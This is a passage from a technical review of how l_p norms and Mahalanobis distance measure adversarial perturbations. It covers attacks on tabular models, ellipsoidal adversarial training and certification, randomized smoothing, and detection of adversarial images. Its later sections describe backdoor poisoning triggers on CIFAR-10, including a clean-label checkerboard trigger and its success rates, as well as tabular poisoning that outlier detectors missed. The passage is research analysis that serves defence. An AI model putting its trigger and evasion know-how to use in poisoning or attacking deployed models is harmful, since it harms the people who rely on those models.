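| Higgs | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 0.19–0.25 | 0.63–1.00 |
| Higgs | DeepFool, C&W | 0.01–0.07 | 0.12–0.25 |
| Electricity | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 0.89 | 0.60–0.88 |
| Electricity | DeepFool | 0.10 | 0.12–0.39 |
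| Electricity | C&W | 0.17 | 0.02–0.09 |

Within each dataset, the attacks with an l_inf budget make longer perturbations and produce more outliers than DeepFool and C&W, so the two measures give the same broad ranking. The l_inf attacks change almost every feature by up to the full budget ε, whatever the correlations. If the signs of the changes were random, the average of m² would be ε² times the sum of 1/λ over the eigenvalues of Σ. One low-variance direction can dominate that sum. At the budget of 0.07 selected for Higgs in the benchmark, a single direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 would bring m to about 7.

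Some attacks make longer changes than others partly because their budgets are larger. According to the benchmark, these comparisons use a standard budget of 0.3 for the l_inf attacks. But PGD's changes on Breast Cancer have an average length of 2.11 against FT-Transformer, and the maximum under that budget is 1.64, reached by changing all 30 features by 0.3. The lengths fit the separately tuned budgets in the paper's appendix, which are 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM here. The paper attributes PGD's much longer changes to how it searches, but a budget ten times BIM's is a simpler explanation.

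The printed formula for the outlier rate uses the size of the change, but the software seems to have used the altered record's distance from the data mean. On jm1, a dataset of software defects, C&W changed none of the features of the logistic regression's inputs, yet C&W's outlier rate is at least 0.16 for every model. A change of zero has a Mahalanobis size of zero, so the printed formula would have counted no outliers for the logistic regression. The journal version, which He and colleagues published online in November 2025, defines the distance as measured from the mean, although its formula for the outlier rate still contains the original record.

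If so, many clean records in jm1 are already outliers. The benchmark gives no outlier rates for clean records, so it's unclear how much of each figure is due to the attack.

### Where the rankings disagree

The clearest reversal is on Electricity with logistic regression. C&W's changes are longer than DeepFool's (0.17 against 0.10), but at most 9 percent of its records are outliers, compared with at least 12 percent of DeepFool's. Since the data and the model are the same, differences in scaling can't explain the reversal. C&W may have moved records along directions in which the data vary more, or moved some of them towards the mean. The published averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

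On Higgs with FT-Transformer, neither norm reflects the large difference in outlier rates among the three l_inf attacks. The attacks have the same selected budget and similar l_2 lengths, between 0.19 and 0.25, but FGSM makes every record an outlier, while PGD does so for 67 percent of records and BIM for 63 percent.

The measures disagree even more across datasets. The l_inf attacks on Electricity are about four times as long in l_2 as those on Higgs (0.89 against 0.25), but produce fewer outliers. If the data were Gaussian and the changes independent of the records, changes of Mahalanobis size m = 6.3 would make 98 percent of altered records exceed the Higgs cut-off, and changes of size m = 4.7 would make 88 percent exceed the Electricity cut-off. This is roughly 25 units of Mahalanobis size per unit of l_2 length on Higgs and 5 on Electricity. Scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 therefore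 does not make an l_2 budget comparable between tables.

The outlier rate is also limited as a ranking, because it can't exceed 1 and so barely separates attacks that are close to that limit. On Adult, PGD's changes against the neural network have a length of 4.42, more than twice that of the other l_inf attacks, but all three have outlier rates near 1. An average Mahalanobis distance would have shown whether PGD's records were further out than the other attacks'.

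The benchmark also combines l_2 length, sparsity, outlier rate and sensitivity into one imperceptibility score, in which lower is better. The score is a harmonic mean, which small values dominate, so one good result can offset three bad ones. An attack that makes changes of length 0.01 but alters every feature, turns every record into an outlier and has a sensitivity of 1 would score about 0.04, well below the benchmark's limit of 0.18 for an imperceptible attack. The benchmark's conclusion that DeepFool best balances success and imperceptibility depends on this score.

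### Categories and the covariance matrix

Most of these experiments use one-hot encoding, which replaces a categorical feature with one column for each possible value. A record has a 1 in the column for its own value and 0 in the others. The columns for each categorical feature therefore add up to 1, so their sum has no variance and Σ has no inverse. Adult has eight categorical features, so it has at least eight directions with zero variance.

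An attack that sets the marital status columns to 0.7 for married, 0.1 for divorced and zero for the rest breaks the rule that a feature's one-hot columns sum to 1. Its Mahalanobis size is therefore infinite, though a pseudoinverse would ignore the violation. This matters most for PGD, which changed about half of the one-hot columns in the benchmark, while FGSM and BIM changed almost none of them when attacking neural networks. The benchmark's formulas use an inverse and do not specify a substitute.

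Even a valid switch between categories can have a misleading size. Take one categorical feature on its own, and suppose that shares p and q of the records have the old and new values. Restricting Σ to changes that keep the sum at 1 gives

m² = 1/p + 1/q.

Switching from a value held by 50 percent of records to one held by 40 percent has a Mahalanobis size of m = 2.1, while switching to one held by 1 percent has m = 10.1. Both switches have an l_2 length of 1.41. The Mahalanobis size accounts for rarity, but it is also 10.1 for the reverse switch, from the rare value to the common one, even though that switch makes the record more ordinary.

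Neither measure indicates whether a change is permissible. In the 2024 study, DeepFool's attack on the neural network changed the recorded race in about 10 percent of the Adult records and marital status in 17 percent. A reviewer with access to the original records would notice such a change even if the new record was typical of the data.

### Attacks in a learned latent space

Measuring distance in a different space can avoid the problems of one-hot columns. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a code of 8 or 16 numbers and reconstructs the record from it. The attack changes the code instead of the record. The paper compares this attack with FGSM and PGD on six datasets and three models, and counts a record as an outlier if the Mahalanobis distance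 between its code and the mean of the training codes is too large. FGSM and PGD both used an l_inf budget of 0.5 throughout.

| Dataset | Outliers, FGSM and PGD (%) | Outliers, latent-space attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 100 | 8.1–17.8 |
| Covertype | 92.4–100 | 26.6–36.1 |
| Adult | 78.2–90.0 | 9.0–16.5 |
| German Credit | 20.9–88.1 | 0–5.0 |
| Pendigits | 0–0.5 | 4.5–8.6 |
| Electricity | 0 | 2.2–4.5 |

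The l_inf norm predicts these outlier rates poorly. With the same l_inf budget, attacks turn every record into an outlier on Phishing, a dataset of website features, and none on Electricity. The rate differs between attacks even for the same model and dataset. For the neural network on German Credit, it is 78.0 percent with FGSM and 21.3 percent with PGD.

Latent-space attacks had higher outlier rates on Pendigits and Electricity, although the paper concludes that their rates are lower across all datasets. On German Credit the latent-space attack produced few outliers, but it succeeded only 9 to 13 percent of the time, compared with at least 87 percent for FGSM and PGD. The autoencoder had only 1,000 records to learn from and reconstructed them poorly.

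The cut-off may be too high. The printed rule compares the unsquared distance to the chi-squared quantile for squared distances, which sets the cut-off at 15.5 instead of 3.9 for a code of 8 numbers. The results on Electricity suggest that the software used the same rule. If the codes are roughly Gaussian, a correct 5 percent cut-off should flag about 25 of 500 unaltered records, but the software flagged none of the 500 records altered by FGSM or PGD on any of the three models.

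### Testing detection independently

The latent-space results are also partly circular. The attack penalises the squared length of the change to the code, and the autoencoder's training pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian, for which l_2 length and Mahalanobis size are equal. The attack therefore limits nearly the same quantity that He and colleagues use to evaluate it. A detector applied to the reconstructed records might rank the attacks differently.

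The circularity objection also applies to the benchmark. If a record counts as detectable when its Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold, distant records are easier to detect by definition. Showing that the distance predicts detection requires human reviewers or a detector that does not use the distance. One could hold the l_2 length of the changes fixed, vary their Mahalanobis size, and record how often they are detected. The 2024 study included a check of some altered records against medical reference ranges and common knowledge, but no independent reviewers tried to find them.

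*CatBack* (2025) reports tests of backdoor poisoning against independent detectors. Isolation Forest, a common outlier detector, found none of the poisoned rows in two tables, and a second detector, DBSCAN, did little better. These results come from a single attack setting, so they don't show whether triggers with a larger Mahalanobis size would have been easier to find.

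## Experiments that train and certify models against each kind of perturbation

A defender can also use either measure to decide which perturbations a model should withstand. In adversarial training, the defender searches a chosen region for the perturbation that raises the model's loss most, then adjusts the model to lower its loss on the perturbed input, and repeats this throughout training. The region is usually the l_2 ball, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε. Limiting the Mahalanobis size instead gives the ellipsoid

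‖Σ^(−1/2)δ‖₂ ≤ ε,

which extends ε standard deviations of the clean data along each eigenvector. For height and arm span with ε = 1, the ellipsoid extends 1.38 along (1, 1) and 0.32 along (1, −1), while the ball extends 1 in both directions.

For a linear model with score θᵀx, the worst perturbation in the ball changes the score by ε‖θ‖₂. The worst one in the ellipsoid changes it by ε√(θᵀΣθ), which is ε standard deviations of the clean scores. Suppose the two classes are Gaussian, centred at μ and −μ, and Σ is the covariance within each. The error rate under attack is then

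Φ((ε‖θ‖₂ − θᵀμ)/√(θᵀΣθ)) for the ball and

Φ(ε − θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ)) for the ellipsoid.

For every ε, the θ that minimises the error rate under perturbations in the ellipsoid also minimises it without an attack, so the defender loses no clean accuracy. For perturbations in the ball, the best θ generally changes with ε, and robustness can reduce clean accuracy.

A good defence against one kind of perturbation can be a poor defence against the other. In *Robust Linear Regression*, Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) prove that gradient descent with early stopping is within a constant factor of optimal against l_2 attacks but can be arbitrarily far from optimal against Mahalanobis attacks. Transforming the data to suit the attack before training solves the problem.

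### Training on malware, credit and spam data

Erdemir and colleagues ran the founding experiment on ellipsoidal adversarial training in 2021. They trained four-layer networks to recognise malware, bad credit risks and spammers, and perturbed only samples of those classes during training. They compared the l_2 ball with ellipsoids based on the covariance of either all the training data or only the target class, which the attacker wants to imitate. They also tried weighting features individually, based on either their correlation with the label or their Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to the model's output. They chose ε for each method so that the average l_2 length of the training perturbations was about the same across methods.

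The table gives the defence success rate, the share of altered samples that the model still recognised, in percent.

| Data | Average l_2 length in training | l_2 ball | Shapley weights | Correlation weights | Ellipsoid, all data | Ellipsoid, target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 6.7 | 86.3 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
| Windows malware | 25 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
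| PDF malware | 1 | 87.4 | – | – | – | 92.9 |
| Credit | 0.3 | 66.4 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 67.1 | 69.0 |
| Credit | 1 | 70.6 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Spam | 0.3 | 58.3 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 69.4 | 67.9 |
| Spam | 0.7 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 89.1 |
| Spam | 1 | 87.3 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 93.3 | 92.5 |

The PDF attacks came from EvadeML, a program that adds, removes and swaps objects in real files. Against ordinary training, 88.9 percent of them succeeded. Replacing the ball with the target-class ellipsoid cut the success rate from 12.6 to 7.1 percent and slightly raised clean accuracy, from 97.6 to 97.8 percent. This is a substantial gain against an attack that neither method trained on. However, Erdemir and colleagues report no feature weights for this dataset, so the gain may come from rescaling the features rather than from accounting for their correlations.

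On the other datasets, feature weights that ignore correlation achieved much of the same gain and sometimes more. The credit results are especially weak evidence because they rest on 155 altered records, so each record accounts for 0.65 percentage points. On the spam data, gains were large at some lengths but not all, and at a length of 0.7 the target-class ellipsoid did slightly worse than the ball.

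Limiting training perturbations to the features an attacker can change helped more than using either measure. The attacks on Windows malware add bytes to a file, which affects only three groups of features. When Erdemir and colleagues perturbed only those groups in training, the success rate at length 25 was 95.8 percent. Over the six lengths they tried, this method beat the ball by 2.6 to 7.4 points, while the target-class ellipsoid beat the ball by 0.5 to 2.7 points.

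The training procedure may also have failed to explore the whole ellipsoid. Each step of the search follows the ordinary gradient of the loss, and if the perturbation leaves the ellipsoid, the procedure shrinks it without changing its direction. For a linear model, the search never turns towards the high-variance directions, in which the ellipsoid allows the longest perturbations. If the model's score were height, for example, the search would alter height alone and change the score by 0.44ε. Raising arm span as well allows a change of ε, the largest possible within the ellipsoid. A deep network's gradient changes direction during the search, so the shortfall may be smaller.

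### Robustness to l_2 attacks

On the spam data, training in the l_2 ball did not give the best protection against l_2 attacks. Erdemir and colleagues attacked models trained at an average perturbation length of 0.3. For the attacks they used projected gradient descent, which is also the l_2 method that the uniform defence used in training. They also tested a combined defence, whose perturbations had to lie in both the ellipsoid and the ball.

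| Length allowed to the attack | Trained in l_2 ball | Trained in both | Trained in ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 47.9 | 61.8 |
| 0.7 | 20.9 | 31.5 | 46.3 |

A likely reason is that the methods had equal average lengths but different maximum lengths. An ellipsoid with the same average length as a ball includes longer perturbations along high-variance directions, so the model trains against some stronger attacks. The combined defence excludes these longer perturbations and loses about half the advantage. The rest must have another cause, since every perturbation in the combined defence was also available to the l_2 defence. At a training length of 0.5, the three defences hardly differed, with success rates of 86.5, 87.2 and 87.7 percent against attacks of length 0.7.

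### What the consistency theorem proves

Erdemir and colleagues argue that the ellipsoid produces more realistic attacks. They call an altered input γ-consistent if its probability density is at least γ under a zero-mean Gaussian with the class's covariance Σ. By their supporting theorem, a smaller Mahalanobis limit guarantees a higher density.

But the proof evaluates the density at δ instead of x + δ. It shows that adding the perturbation to the mean would give a plausible record, but doesn't establish whether the record the attacker actually altered is plausible. In the height and arm span example, a record at (2, −2) has a Mahalanobis distance of 8.9 from the mean. Adding a perturbation of size 0.73 leaves it at least 8.2 away, so the altered record is still extremely implausible.

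A weaker statement is true. By the triangle inequality,

D(x + δ) ≤ D(x) + m,

so a perturbation of size m moves a record at most m further from the mean. This is useful if the original record was typical of the class that the attacker wants to imitate, but a piece of malware may be far from the average benign file before anyone alters it.

Their numerical check has the same limitation, because it also measures the perturbations. Over 1,660 altered spam records, m² averaged 2.1 for perturbations from the ball and 1.28 for perturbations from the ellipsoid. They also plotted the altered records in two dimensions, where those from the ellipsoid overlapped more with legitimate accounts. The plot is more relevant evidence, though only visual.

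### Certifying with linear programming

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against attacks that its search missed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a given region changes the model's prediction for a particular input. Erdemir and colleagues adapted two certification methods to ellipsoidal regions.

One certification method uses linear programming and applies to networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. The bend at zero makes it hard to find the worst perturbation exactly. The method therefore calculates a lower and an upper bound on each unit's input, and replaces the graph of the unit's output between those bounds with a triangle that contains it. Linear programming then finds the smallest lead of the correct class over the other class that the triangles allow. The triangles include outputs that the real network can't produce, so the true smallest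 lead is at least as large as the calculated one. The answer is certified if the calculated lead is positive, but the input may still be safe if it isn't.

The shape of the region affects this calculation through a penalty subtracted from the lead. The method works backwards through the relaxed network to obtain a vector of sensitivities, ν. The penalty is ε‖ν‖₂ for the ball and ε√(νᵀΣν) for the ellipsoid, the same expressions as for a linear model. The ellipsoid is therefore easier to certify when the network is most sensitive to low-variance directions. The shape also affects the bounds on the hidden units.

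Erdemir and colleagues tried to certify 1,000 spammers with ε = 0.3. The table gives the percentage they certified.

| Region | Model trained in l_2 ball | Model trained in target-class ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| l_2 ball | 34.7 | 43.0 |
| Shapley weights | 72.6 | 74.7 |
| Correlation weights | 76.8 | 78.4 |
| Ellipsoid, either covariance | 80.2 | 81.3 |

For the same l_2-trained model, the share rises from 34.7 percent for the ball to 80.2 percent for the ellipsoid. The two percentages are about different sets of perturbations, so the increase doesn't show that the ellipsoid gives a better certificate. The sets can differ in size even with the same ε. With standardised features, which the experiments used, the ellipsoid based on all the data has a smaller volume than the ball if any features are correlated, and the same volume otherwise. For height and arm span, it has 44 percent of the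 ball's area. With 31 features, the number in the spam data, and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it would have about one eight-thousandth of the ball's volume. It would still extend beyond the ball in its longest direction, so certifying one region wouldn't certify the other.

The results for the feature weights are harder to explain. As printed, the formula scales the weights so that none exceeds 1. The weighted region then contains the whole ball and should be harder to certify, yet the reported share is more than twice as high. The software probably scaled the regions differently.

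Comparing two models on the same region avoids these problems. Training in the ellipsoid instead of the ball raised the certified share by about 8 percentage points when certifying over the ball, but by only 1 point when certifying over the ellipsoid.

### Certifying with correlated noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. The defender adds random noise to the input many times and takes the classifier's most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with covariance Σ, and the classifier gives the winning answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Adding δ to the input shifts the distribution of noisy inputs without changing its covariance. This is the detection problem with a known perturbation, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the worst case. After the shift, the winning answer still has a probability of at least

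Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − m),

where m is the Mahalanobis size of δ under the noise covariance. The answer therefore can't change while m is below Φ⁻¹(p), which is 2.33 for p = 0.99. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and no correlation, this becomes an l_2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), the standard certificate that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019.

*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) proves the general version. The theorem in Erdemir and colleagues mistakenly uses quantiles of a chi distribution instead of a Gaussian. With 31 features and p = 0.99, this gives a limit of 1.72 instead of 2.33, so in this case the limit is stricter than necessary.

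In their smoothing experiments, Erdemir and colleagues matched the average l_2 length of the certified perturbations at 2.8. For the l_2-trained model, they certified 51.0 percent of spam samples with uncorrelated noise and 66.5 percent with noise based on the target-class covariance. For the ellipsoid-trained model, the shares were 61.8 and 90.1 percent. Matching the average length makes the comparison fairer than using the same ε, but the regions still have different shapes.

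### Comparing regions by volume

Eiras and colleagues propose two ways to compare certificates. One certificate is better than another if its region contains the other's. One can also compare the regions by volume. For an ellipsoid, they multiply the certified limit on m by the geometric mean of the noise standard deviations to get the proxy radius, which is the radius of a ball with the same volume. By contrast, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) finds that the certified l_2 radius depends only on the smallest noise variance. The l_2 radius is that of the largest ball that fits inside the region.

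For each input, ANCER looks for the largest-volume ellipsoid that contains the best l_2 ball. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with ordinary noise, the average certified l_2 radius was 0.72 with one fixed noise level, 1.12 with a level chosen for each image, and 1.45 with ANCER. ANCER's average proxy radius was 1.77. ANCER fits its ellipsoids to the model's decision boundary rather than to the covariance of the data. It also varies the noise only pixel by pixel, so the ellipsoids can't tilt to follow correlations. *RANCER* (Rumezhak et al., 2023) extended the method to tilted ellipsoids.

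A certified region with a larger volume doesn't necessarily match the shape of the data. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) projects each CIFAR-10 image onto the 450 principal components with the most variance and adds noise only to those components. The projection removes perturbations along the other 2,622 components, so they can't change the model's prediction, however large they are. The certified region is therefore longest in the low-variance directions, where a Mahalanobis ellipsoid is thinnest.

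The median volume of this region within the range of valid pixel values was 706 orders of magnitude larger than ANCER's. Because volume multiplies over 3,072 dimensions, the proxy radius was larger by a factor of only 1.7, the 3,072nd root of the volume ratio. Clean accuracy was 85.8 percent, compared with 87.4 percent for ANCER.

### Noise that depends on the input

If a defender chooses new noise for each input, the certificate for x depends on the defender using the same noise for x + δ. But a real system receives only x + δ and might choose different noise for it. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, show that for CIFAR-10 and p = 0.999, no certificate is possible if the noise level at the altered input is less than 95.3 percent of the level at the original. For ImageNet, whose images are larger, the threshold is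 99.4 percent.

The reason is that noise vectors with many features have very predictable lengths. With 3,072 features, reducing the noise level by 4.7 percent lowers the expected squared length by 3.6 standard deviations. A classifier could detect the change from the length alone and predict a different class.

ANCER stores the regions it has already certified and checks new inputs against them, so its answers depend on the order of the inputs. Pfrommer and colleagues omit this memory from their comparison and treat the resulting volumes as an optimistic estimate for ANCER.

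Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, use a neural network to choose the noise from the clean input, and keep that noise fixed for all perturbations. They report that 65 percent of CIFAR-10 images are certified correctly at an l_2 radius of 2.25, compared with 23 percent for the best earlier method in their table. Their proof is valid for a classifier that keeps the original noise, but a deployed system doesn't have the clean input. The network also chooses an average offset to add to the image, so in principle it could recognise the clean image's class and choose an offset that makes that class obvious. The certified radius could then be very large, even though an attacker who altered the image might also change the offset. The reported radii are therefore not guarantees for a system that chooses its noise from the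 input it receives.

The theorem allows correlated noise, but the experiments only vary the amount of noise at each pixel. A full covariance matrix for a 224-by-224 colour image has about 23 billion entries, which take up about 90 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, reintroduce correlation by estimating a covariance from the 500 training samples nearest to each input. They hold this local covariance fixed, and the certified region is its Mahalanobis ellipsoid. They aim to certify robustness to natural variation, such as a slightly larger lesion in an X-ray, rather than to an attacker who can add any pattern.

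They certified 92 percent of 100 CelebA photographs in a smile-recognition test using correlated noise at a scale of 0.5, compared with 45 percent using uncorrelated noise. As with the spam results, the same scale gives different regions for the two kinds of noise. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a pixel's variance can't exceed about 0.25, so the correlated noise has at most about a quarter of the total variance of the uncorrelated noise. Five hundred neighbours also vary in at most 499 directions, far fewer than the number of pixels. The certified region has zero width in the remaining directions, so it excludes almost every change to a single pixel.

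*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) describes a classifier that represents each class by an ellipsoid, but certifies that classifier against l_2 attacks, even though an ellipsoidal certificate would seem natural.

### Choosing a budget

An l_p budget needs no data beyond a fixed scale for the features. It stays the same when the data change, so two laboratories using the same budget know they are testing the same perturbations. An ellipsoid changes whenever someone estimates Σ from new data, and any estimation error or masking affects it.

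An ellipsoid can also permit changes that should alter the model's prediction. In German Credit, loan amount and duration have a correlation of 0.62. Considering only these two features, raising both by two standard deviations has a Mahalanobis size of 2.2, while raising only the amount by two standard deviations has a size of 2.5. The first change is smaller because it follows the correlation, but a larger, longer loan may be riskier, and a model that ignores the change would then be wrong.

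This problem is especially serious when Σ is the covariance of the pooled data, which includes the gap between the classes. For two equally common classes, the Mahalanobis distance between their centres is then always less than 2, however well separated they are. A budget of ε = 2 therefore allows a perturbation that turns a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. Using the within-class covariance avoids this if ε is well below half the distance between the centres.

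An l_p budget suits an attacker who can change the features directly and whose input nobody checks for plausibility, such as someone who submits a digital image to an automated system. Robustness within the ellipsoid could give false reassurance against such an attacker. With ε = 0.3 in the height and arm-span example, the ellipsoid covers a change of only 0.09 along (1, −1), and the model might fail just beyond that.

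An ellipsoid suits natural variation, or an attacker who must preserve the usual relationships between features, such as a loan applicant whose form must look credible. If the defender knows which features the attacker can alter, the malware results suggest building that knowledge into the perturbation region before choosing between the two measures.

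## Experiments on images measured in pixel space

The values of neighbouring pixels in a photograph are positively correlated, so brightening two neighbours together has a smaller Mahalanobis size than brightening one and darkening the other by the same amount. The difference is much greater across a whole image, because smooth patterns, such as a gradual brightening from left to right, lie along high-variance directions, while patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel lie along low-variance directions.

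### The covariance of images

Suppose the correlation along a row is 0.9 between neighbouring pixels, 0.81 between pixels two apart, and so on. In a long row, the variance along a uniform pattern is then 19 times that of a single pixel, and the variance along an alternating pattern is one nineteenth that of a single pixel. Two perturbations of equal l_2 length can therefore differ in Mahalanobis size by a factor of 19. If the correlation falls in the same way down the columns, and the row and column correlations multiply, the factor for a large image is 361.

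The range can be even wider for real images. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) found in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* that the eigenvalues of many image datasets spread over a factor of more than a million, so perturbations of equal l_2 length can differ a thousandfold in Mahalanobis size. They also found that eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues matched waves of higher spatial frequency, which repeat more times over a given distance.

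Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, explain why the eigenvectors resemble waves. In a large, varied collection of images, the covariance of two pixels depends on how far apart they are and in which direction, but hardly on where they are in the picture. When this holds, the eigenvectors approach sinusoids as the images get larger, and each eigenvalue is the average power at the frequency of its sinusoid. In CIFAR-10, the power is highest at low frequencies and falls as the frequency increases. For images of finite size this is only an approximation, and *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) warns that it is hard to establish how good the approximation is for small patches.

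The covariance matrix leaves out much of what makes a picture look natural. Random noise that matches the average power of a set of photographs at each frequency has nearly the same covariance as the photographs, but looks clearly different from them. A single matrix also averages over very different surroundings. A faint alternating pattern is much more unusual in a clear sky than in grass, but a fixed trigger has the same Mahalanobis size m on both. *The local low-dimensionality of natural images* (2014) instead describes an image by a map of covariances that vary from place to place.

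### Adversarial images in whitened components

An early experiment suggested that adversarial images stand out along low-variance directions. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) whitened each image and ordered its coordinates from the highest-variance component to the lowest. Their detection score was the variance of the last coordinates, which should be about 1 in a typical clean image. This score is close to the low-variance part of the squared Mahalanobis distance D², divided by the number of coordinates, and the defender can compute it without the original image.

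The table gives the area under the curve for the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step, and for the iterative attack, which takes many small ones. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Tiny-ImageNet contains small colour photographs.

| Dataset | First coordinate used | Fast gradient sign | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000th | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500th of 3,072 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
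| MNIST | 700th of 784 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every fast gradient sign image scored more than ten standard deviations from the average clean image. On MNIST, the difference was more than 10 billion standard deviations, which suggests that something unusual about the dataset caused it.

Carlini and Wagner (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, 2017) repeated the analysis on MNIST, confirmed the difference and found its cause. The creators of MNIST centred smaller pictures of digits on a 28-by-28 grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always zero. The last 74 principal components lie mostly on these pixels and contain less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Adversarial images usually have slightly positive values there. This change has a very small l_p norm but a very large Mahalanobis distance. A defender could detect it without a covariance matrix by checking whether the border pixels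 are zero.

On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and clean images, and concluded that an emphasis on low-variance components is not an intrinsic property of adversarial examples. However, they compared the average absolute size of each component over many images, while the original detector calculated a variance within each whitened image. Their attack also differed from the original one, because it searched for the shortest successful perturbation. In another experiment in the same paper, this attack's perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an average l_2 length of 0.169. A fast gradient sign step of 10/255, the size used in 2016, has a length of up to 2.17, about 13 times as long. Lengthening a perturbation that much without changing its direction would make m² about 165 times as large.

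The re-test shows that the 2016 detection rates for CIFAR-10 don't carry over to an attack that makes much smaller changes, but it doesn't show that those rates were wrong. The first result may have depended as much on the size of the perturbations as on their direction, and neither paper reports the Mahalanobis sizes that would separate these two effects.

Carlini and Wagner also applied the kernel test of Grosse and colleagues, which had often detected adversarial inputs from samples of only about 50. Against the new attack, the test found no significant difference between adversarial and natural CIFAR-10 images, even with 10,000 images. This may be partly because kernel tests commonly use the Euclidean distance between images. If each pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.25, two random CIFAR-10 images are about 20 apart, so a shift of 0.169 hardly changes the distance between them.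 The same shift could be much easier to detect after whitening, but Carlini and Wagner did not report a whitened version of the test.

### Four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues compared the triggers of four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10: BadNets, which adds a square patch; WaNet, which warps the image slightly; Adaptive Patch; and Adaptive Blend. For each dimension of the data, they divided the absolute difference between clean and triggered images by the standard deviation, to measure the change relative to normal variation. By this measure, WaNet and the two adaptive attacks changed the low-variance dimensions more than BadNets did.

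They interpret this as support for their theorem that the best triggers lie along low-variance directions, but the evidence is weak. The results appear only in a plot, and the description doesn't specify whether the dimensions are pixels or principal components. If they are pixels, the measure rescales each feature separately and ignores correlation. The plot also shows no attack success rates to compare with the shifts. WaNet moves pixels by an amount that varies smoothly over the image, so the resulting change in pixel values depends on the image, and no single m describes it.

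In a second experiment, they made the patch brighter but left it in the same corner. On CIFAR-10, the share of triggered images that the model assigned to the attacker's class rose from 87 percent at a pixel value of 15 to 99 percent at 30, on a scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 90 to 93 percent. The rise in the attack's success rate confirms that the patch's size as a perturbation matters, but scaling a fixed pattern increases its l_2 norm and its Mahalanobis size by the same factor, so the experiment can't show which measure better predicts success.

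### Eight patterns under one protocol

The 2026 checkerboard study by Yang and colleagues compares the measures more directly, because it holds the l_p norms fixed and changes the pattern. They score each trigger by its Fisher discriminant ratio, which is the squared distance between the means of the clean and triggered images along the direction that best separates them, divided by the sum of the two variances along that direction. If the trigger is the same for every image and no pixel reaches black or white, the ratio equals m²/2, where m is the trigger's Mahalanobis size, so the ratio ranks triggers in the same order as Mahalanobis size.

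All eight patterns were tested in the same clean-label attack, which altered 20 of the 50,000 training images and targeted a ResNet-18. Results are averages over five runs. Seven of the patterns change each of an image's 3,072 numbers by exactly 10/255, some up and some down, so before clipping at black and white they have the same l_inf norm (0.039), l_2 norm (2.17), l_1 norm (120) and l_0 count (3,072). Yet their attack success rates ranged from 4 to 96 percent. The eighth pattern was random noise spread evenly between -10/255 and 10/255, with an l_2 norm of about 1.25. It succeeded 0.6 percent of the time.

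The study doesn't list the Mahalanobis sizes of the patterns, but simple models of image covariance give rough estimates. The table compares five patterns with identical l_p norms under three models, giving each size as a multiple of the checkerboard's. The first model is the study's own prior, which penalises differences between horizontal and vertical neighbours. Under this prior, the size of each of these patterns depends only on the number of neighbouring pairs with opposite signs, apart from a constant that the table omits. The second model assumes that power falls with the square of the frequency, a common approximation for photographs. The third multiplies correlations of 0.9 per pixel along rows and columns, as in the earlier example.

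| Pattern | Neighbours with opposite signs | m, study's prior | m, power model | m, product model | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 1,984 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.72 |
| Vertical stripes | 992 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 84.01 |
| Horizontal stripes | 992 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 58.44 |
| Checkerboard of 2-by-2 blocks | 960 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 33.93 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | about 992 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 4.15 |

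The checkerboard has the largest Mahalanobis size under all three models and was also the most effective pattern, which no l_p norm would have predicted. Mahalanobis size doesn't explain how the other patterns ranked in effectiveness. Salt-and-pepper noise, in which each pixel is randomly lighter or darker, is at least as large as the block pattern under every model but succeeded about an eighth as often. The two stripe patterns have equal sizes under any covariance that is the same for rows and columns, yet their success rates differ by 26 percentage points. Real photographs may not have this symmetry, so the true sizes of the stripes could differ somewhat.

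Yang and colleagues also reduced the checkerboard's strength from 10/255 to 4/255, which cut its l_1, l_2 and l_inf norms and its Mahalanobis size to 40 percent of their original values. It still succeeded 37 percent of the time. Full-strength salt-and-pepper noise is larger than this weakened checkerboard in all three norms, and in Mahalanobis size under all three covariance models, but it succeeded only 4 percent of the time.

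### Colour, regularity and the model

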